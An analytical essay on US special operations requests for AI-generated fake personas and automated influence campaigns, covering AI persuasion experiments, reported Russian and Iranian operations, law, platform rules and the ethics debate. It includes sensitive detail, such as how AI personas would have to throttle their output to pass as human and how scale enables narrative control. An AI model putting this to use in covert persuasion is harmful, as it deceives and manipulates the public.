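AI is now very good at changing people's minds in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

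Ordinary people moved opinion 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research. The AI outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points. In another study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

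This finding matters for covert personas because an account posing as a fisherman would soon be exposed if it produced 300 well-sourced words in under a second. To pass for human, the software would have to give up its advantage over the best debaters, but it would still match them and could hold thousands of conversations at once. That may be enough for SOCOM, whose request is explicitly about increasing the "scale" of influence operations.

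However, the participants had agreed to a long discussion, and they were Britons considering British policies. People who get a message from a stranger on social media can ignore it or block the sender. AI also seems to have less of an advantage in one-off posts than in conversation. Tadepalli's 2026 review, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was on average about as persuasive as humans. The results varied with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

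Evidence from actual campaigns is much weaker. Tadepalli argues that no evidence shows AI persuasion at work outside experiments, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), an October 2026 review, concluded that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) likewise suggested that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than persuasion in a study. The absence of evidence is only partly reassuring, since a covert campaign that worked well might go unnoticed.

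OpenAI's severity ratings provide some evidence of reach. The company rates most of the influence campaigns it finds 1 or 2 out of 6. On its scale, a 2 means activity on several platforms with little sign that real people picked it up. The Iranian operation that it rated 4 in October 2026 placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though Johnson reports that they often attracted few comments or reactions. The Russian operation, rated 5, spread a fake audio clip about water being cut off in La Paz, which the Bolivian government publicly denied.

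A high rating means that a story travelled far enough for journalists or officials to respond, but it does not measure how many people believed it. The Russian operation was also far from fully automated. It ran a sham research centre whose Latin American employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's output seemed to be the employees' own research. The operatives used ChatGPT to make fake documents, and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) adds that they also used it to update their bosses. The highest-rated operation thus combined AI with deceived human staff, which offers little support for removing people from such work.

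In 2025 Brooking told Biddle that Russia's automated influence programme was "not very good" and that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective". La Tilde's garbled pictures did not change his mind, and he called its content lazy. But he also told The Intercept that AI could let the Pentagon create new sites and change targets much more quickly. The Russian operation in Latin America suggests that his 2025 judgement was too sweeping, at least where people use AI for particular tasks and do the rest themselves.

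A campaign may also succeed without changing anyone's opinion. Researchers at Clemson University tracked fabricated stories about Zelenskyy from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 as they spread through social media and into Google searches. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. SOCOM's wish to "control narratives" is close to that aim, and software that can answer thousands of posts a day could help achieve it even if each reply persuaded almost nobody.

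## The conflict with U.S. warnings, the law and the responses

The main charge against SOCOM and JSOC is hypocrisy. The Intercept argued in a 2024 article that the United States "pursues the exact same technologies and techniques it condemns" in rival states. The charge is fair if officials condemned secret manipulation by any government, but not if they warned only that foreign deepfakes could harm Americans, since that warning is consistent with wanting to use deepfakes abroad.

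### Warnings about harm to Americans

Most official warnings concern harm to Americans and their institutions. In 2018 Marco Rubio, then a senator, called deepfakes "the next wave of attacks against America and Western democracies", according to The Intercept's first article. The defence authorisation act for 2020 ordered a study of foreign deepfakes and created a competition for detection software. It also required intelligence agencies to tell Congress about credible signs that a foreign entity was aiming deepfakes at American elections or politics. In his Modern War Institute article, Tramazzo quotes the act's definition of "machine-manipulated media", which includes recordings that "depict individuals who do not exist". JSOC's invented people would fit that definition, but the act addressed foreign use and did not forbid the American military to make such media.

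The Intercept's 2024 article relies heavily on *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, a September 2023 warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The warning begins, "Threats from synthetic media, such as deepfakes, present a growing challenge". The Intercept's quotation leaves out "Threats from", which makes the agencies seem to object to synthetic media as such, though they wrote that the techniques have "both positive and malicious purposes".

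The agencies worried mainly about criminals who impersonate executives to steal money or enter company networks. In one May 2023 case, someone used a copy of a chief executive's voice and image on a WhatsApp call to a manager. The agencies saw only "limited indications of significant use" by hostile states, though they listed fake online accounts among the threats to government bodies and contractors. CISA (2023) has since archived its announcement of the warning among material that "may not reflect current policy or programs".

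In June 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to offer tools for detecting deepfakes and tracing their makers. DefenseScoop's *Why DIU is looking to speedily buy deepfake detection technology* (2024) quotes unit officials calling deepfake technology "a significant threat to the Department of Defense", especially because American adversaries use it for deception and disinformation. That December the unit announced a two-year, $2.4 million contract with Hive for a prototype detector, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Prototype Deepfake Detection Tech*. No comparable Pentagon contract for making deepfakes is publicly known.

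SOCOM's commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, gave a similar warning at a special operations conference in Honolulu in August 2026. He said hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He said his own staff had played pranks on him with AI, and that an outsider probably could not have spotted the fakes. He proposed exposing hostile behaviour early and credibly. The article does not mention SOCOM's own requests for deepfakes.

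The requests do not contradict any of these warnings, because SOCOM and JSOC do not propose to deceive Americans. But some of the harm officials describe occurs no matter who makes the fake. In 2019 Rubio and Senator Mark Warner wrote to 11 internet companies that democracy would suffer "if the public can no longer trust recorded events or images". Once people learned of a convincing American deepfake, it would add to the distrust that concerned Rubio, Warner and Bradley.

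### Condemnations of manipulation itself

In January 2024 the State Department launched the Framework to Counter Foreign State Information Manipulation, a set of commitments that other governments could endorse. VOA's *US Launches Effort to Combat Foreign Information Manipulation* quotes the department's aim to "protect free and open societies". Governments that joined promised, among other things, to support independent media and fact-checking and to invest in tools for detecting foreign campaigns.

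The *Joint statement by Canada, United States and United Kingdom* (Global Affairs Canada, February 2024) said that foreign information manipulation "undermines democratic values, human rights, governmental processes and political stability". The following month, U.S. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the distortion of public debate by disinformation "a direct threat to freedom of expression itself". James Rubin, who led the State Department's Global Engagement Center, said that governments should be free to convey their views but "should have to admit who they are".

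SOCOM's 2023 request conflicts with that principle. SOCOM asked for "digital deception" and "disinformation campaigns", which would make the United States the foreign state manipulating the people who received the messages. The announcement stayed open while the State Department was recruiting partners for its framework. The reasons in the joint statement, such as human rights and political stability, apply to people in any country, even if, as a defender could argue, the department was criticising authoritarian governments that attack democracies.

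JSOC's request is a less clear case because Rubin was talking about governments that spread their views, whereas JSOC said it wanted personas to gather information. Using a persona only to read and ask questions would deceive people about who was behind it without breaking Rubin's rule, but using it to spread an American message would break the rule. SOCOM's 2025 wish to "suppress dissenting arguments" is hard to reconcile with Blinken's defence of free expression, but by then a new administration had abandoned the framework.

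### What became of the framework

Republicans in Congress blocked an extension of the Global Engagement Center's mandate, and the State Department moved the work to a successor office for countering foreign information manipulation. In March 2025 the department fired roughly 80 of that office's contractors, according to ASIS International (2025), and on 16 April it put the remaining staff of about 40 on paid leave. The department also removed from its website the international agreement, which around two dozen other countries had backed.

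That September the department ended its related agreements with European countries. Rubin called this a "unilateral act of disarmament", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US ends cooperation with Europe on countering disinformation* (2025). Darren Beattie, the acting under-secretary for public diplomacy, told reporters that officials were proud of the decision, The Independent reported. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which served the director of national intelligence, have also been disbanded. A former State Department official told Defense One that the United States was now "largely flying blind".

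The administration's stated reason was that officials had used the successor office to silence Americans, as Rubio, by then secretary of state, put it. In April 2026 the Justice Department settled a lawsuit that accused the Global Engagement Center of promoting technology to suppress Americans' speech online. An official could object to such censorship without opposing the deception of foreigners. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore strongest for 2023 and 2024, when the State Department was condemning covert manipulation and SOCOM was asking for the means to do it.

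Since then, American diplomacy has moved closer to military influence work. Satter (2026) reports in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* that Rubio sent a cable in March 2026 telling diplomats to counter anti-American propaganda and to work with the Pentagon's psychological operations units. The Pentagon has dropped the name MISO and gone back to "Psychological Operations". Embassies are also to recruit local influencers and academics, which the Guardian, quoted by Uren (2026) in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, described as a way to make American-funded messages feel local. An influencer who did not disclose the funding would fail Rubin's test even if no AI were involved.

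### What the law allows

Three bodies of law matter most: the limits on propaganda aimed at Americans, the rules on covert action, and the law of armed conflict.

Congress does not let the Pentagon spend money on propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorises it (10 U.S.C. 2241a). The covert action statute (50 U.S.C. 3093) also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. These limits depend on where the Pentagon directs a message and what it intends, so a foreign campaign is not clearly unlawful just because some Americans happen to see it.

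Americans could easily see online propaganda meant for foreign audiences. A Filipino nurse in California might receive a Tagalog post from relatives in Manila, and an American newspaper might quote a sham news site. Max Rizzuto, a deepfakes researcher at the Atlantic Council, told The Intercept in 2023 that manipulation through unusual channels could get "pretty far" before a local authority stopped it.

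The 2025 request makes this problem worse, because the critics whom SOCOM wants its software to profile and influence may well be Americans. Stanford researchers, for example, helped expose the fake accounts in 2022. To comply with the ban, the software would have to identify which critics are American and exclude them, which is difficult when an account does not reveal its owner's nationality.

The covert action statute also normally requires the president to sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees of Congress when the government wants to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad and hide its role. The statute exempts "traditional" military activities, which under 10 U.S.C. 394(c) include secret military operations in cyberspace. Tramazzo concludes that this "likely exempts" deepfakes used to support military campaigns.

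If the CIA secretly posted a video of an invented Iranian officer to make real officers doubt their orders, the president would have to sign a finding. If the military posted the same video as part of an approved operation, section 394 would probably remove that requirement, although the president or the defence secretary would still have to authorise the operation. The exemption changes who approves the deception and which committees hear about it, but it does not make every deception lawful.

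In armed conflict, deceiving the enemy is generally lawful. Tramazzo gives the example of using deepfakes to make a commander seem to be in several places at once. A force may not commit perfidy, which means winning an enemy's trust in a legal protection in order to kill or injure him. It would be perfidy to lure soldiers into an ambush with a fake video of a Red Cross official promising safe passage. Tramazzo adds that a deepfake of a dead fighter must respect the rules against degrading the dead. The Intercept called the legality of military deepfakes "an open question", but the uncertainty is mostly about particular uses. It is greater outside armed conflict, where the permission to trick an enemy does not apply. Deepfakes used there are subject to a country's own laws and the international rule against coercive interference.

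### What the platforms forbid

A fake persona can break a platform's rules even when it is legal. Meta and Twitter removed the 2022 accounts because of how they behaved, and did not have to show that the posts were false. Facebook and other large platforms also have rules on deepfakes, which deal with misleading footage. An account that used an invented woman's identity to post accurate information about an American naval visit might not violate a deepfake rule, but it would still mislead people about who ran it.

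Platforms have not always enforced these rules against the U.S. military. The Intercept wrote in 2023 that SOCOM had convinced Twitter to permit a network of sham accounts, against Twitter's policies. One of the network's stories accused Iran of stealing the organs of Afghan civilians. The Intercept's original report, from December 2022, had instead traced the request to an official working with CENTCOM, so the episode is weak evidence about SOCOM, though it does show that the military could get an exception by asking.

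Companies that supply AI models can now also intervene, as OpenAI did against the Russian and Iranian operations in October 2026. Operators can avoid that check by running a freely available model on their own computers.

### Whether the military should use such tools

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept in 2024 that JSOC's technology had "no legitimate use cases besides deception". The deceptive purpose is hard to dispute, since JSOC wants people to believe that its invented users are real. A better objection is that some deception is legitimate. Tramazzo argues that deepfakes could hide troop movements in a war and even save lives.

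Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official now at Georgetown University, bases his level of concern on the target. He told Biddle that he would not worry much if foreign soldiers were misled about the time and direction of a special operation. Uren gives a real case from Iran in 2026. While the U.S. military was rescuing a stranded airman, the CIA reportedly planted false information that Americans had already found him and were taking him out by road. The deception had a specific purpose and a small target, and Uren found it hard to imagine how it could harm civilians. He does not mention any use of deepfakes.

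SOCOM's requests do poorly on Lohn's test. In 2023 it wanted data from "local populaces", and in 2025 it wanted models of "entire societies". The campaign against China's vaccine also shows that the military has been willing to deceive civilians about their health. JSOC's personas are harder to judge, because using them in a militant group's forum would raise far less concern than using them in one for political activists.

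Tramazzo would allow deepfakes in armed conflict but not in competition short of it, where he thinks the damage to American credibility outweighs any benefit. He praises General Laura Richardson's vow to tell the truth in Latin America. His distinction is reasonable, but it would be hard to apply to personas. An invented person needs months of ordinary activity before anyone trusts her, so a unit that wanted to use her in a war would have to start deceiving people in peacetime. Some of Tramazzo's own examples also extend beyond armed conflict. He suggests deepfakes to discourage people from joining the Islamic State, but its potential recruits live in many countries that are not at war.

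Rivals' behaviour is the strongest argument for acting in peacetime. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Biddle that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses". One Chinese system, GoLaxy, reportedly scans social media and quickly writes rebuttals to opposing arguments, which is close to what SOCOM requested in 2025. *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues that Russian influence helped create the conditions in which Niger ended its military agreement with the United States. That contributed to the loss of a $280 million American base.

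Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, rejected this reasoning in 2023. He said the Pentagon "should not be fighting fire with fire", because deepfakes make people doubt real recordings as well as false ones. Khlaaf said in 2025 that software bought to defend against a rival's propaganda can also be used to spread it.

Marcellino is probably right that people alone cannot keep up with automated campaigns, but responding quickly does not require hiding the source. The military could use AI to find false stories and answer them within minutes under its own name. Even FDD, which wants a more assertive American response, recommends promoting friendly influencers through official accounts and warns that messaging people see as manipulative can backfire. Secrecy needs a different justification, such as evidence that an audience will not listen to an openly American source. Marcellino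 does not address that in his published remarks.

Khlaaf also predicted that American use would embolden other governments. Iran and China have since run automated campaigns, and Russia was using AI-generated people well before JSOC's list appeared, so American restraint alone would not have stopped them. Restraint would still have made American complaints about those campaigns more credible, and Bradley's strategy of exposing hostile behaviour depends on that credibility.

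Daniel Byman, a Georgetown professor who served on a State Department advisory board, told The Intercept that much of the government needs the public to believe it tells the truth, while other parts have the job of deceiving. He worried that Americans too might become more suspicious of official information. Governments have long managed this tension by keeping spies apart from spokespeople, which can work as long as the public knows which is which. Rubio's instruction that diplomats coordinate with psychological operations units makes that separation harder to maintain.

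Meserole did not rule out deepfakes, but said any military use of them in targeted operations would need "review and oversight". Tramazzo agrees with a January 2023 Brookings report that called for a broad and deliberate process before any democratic government uses deepfakes. Requiring such scrutiny is probably the most practical common ground, since people can support it without first settling whether every use is wrong.

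### SOCOM and Congress

SOCOM did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment in 2023, and the 2024 article contains no reply. In 2025 its spokesman, Dan Lessard, confirmed that SOCOM was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". He said the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework ensures accountability and transparency by requiring human oversight and decision-making. He added that SOCOM's online influence work follows American law and policy and does "not target the American public".

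In his statement, Lessard addressed legality and human control but not the charge of hypocrisy. He did not deny that SOCOM wants to deceive foreign audiences, and he did not promise that its messages would disclose their source. "Transparency" in such a framework can mean just that officials can understand and audit a system, even if they hide it from its audience. His assurance about Americans covers whom SOCOM targets, but not what it would do if a message spread back to the United States.

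No member of Congress appears to have publicly endorsed or challenged the requests, but lawmakers have shown some interest in the wider subject. Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026) reports that the State Department explained its new approach to foreign disinformation after a request from Congress, where there was unease about the administration's methods as elections approached.

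Congress seems to be moving towards supporting military influence work. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the 2026 defence authorisation act and new national security and defence strategies mark a major shift in how the Pentagon views influence. It also criticises the approval process, saying that American officials spend more time getting approval than contesting adversaries. A second Small Wars Journal article notes that the act requires a definition of "cognitive warfare", or efforts to shape how people think and decide. A definition could help Congress oversee such work, but it would not by itself authorise or restrict the use of invented people.
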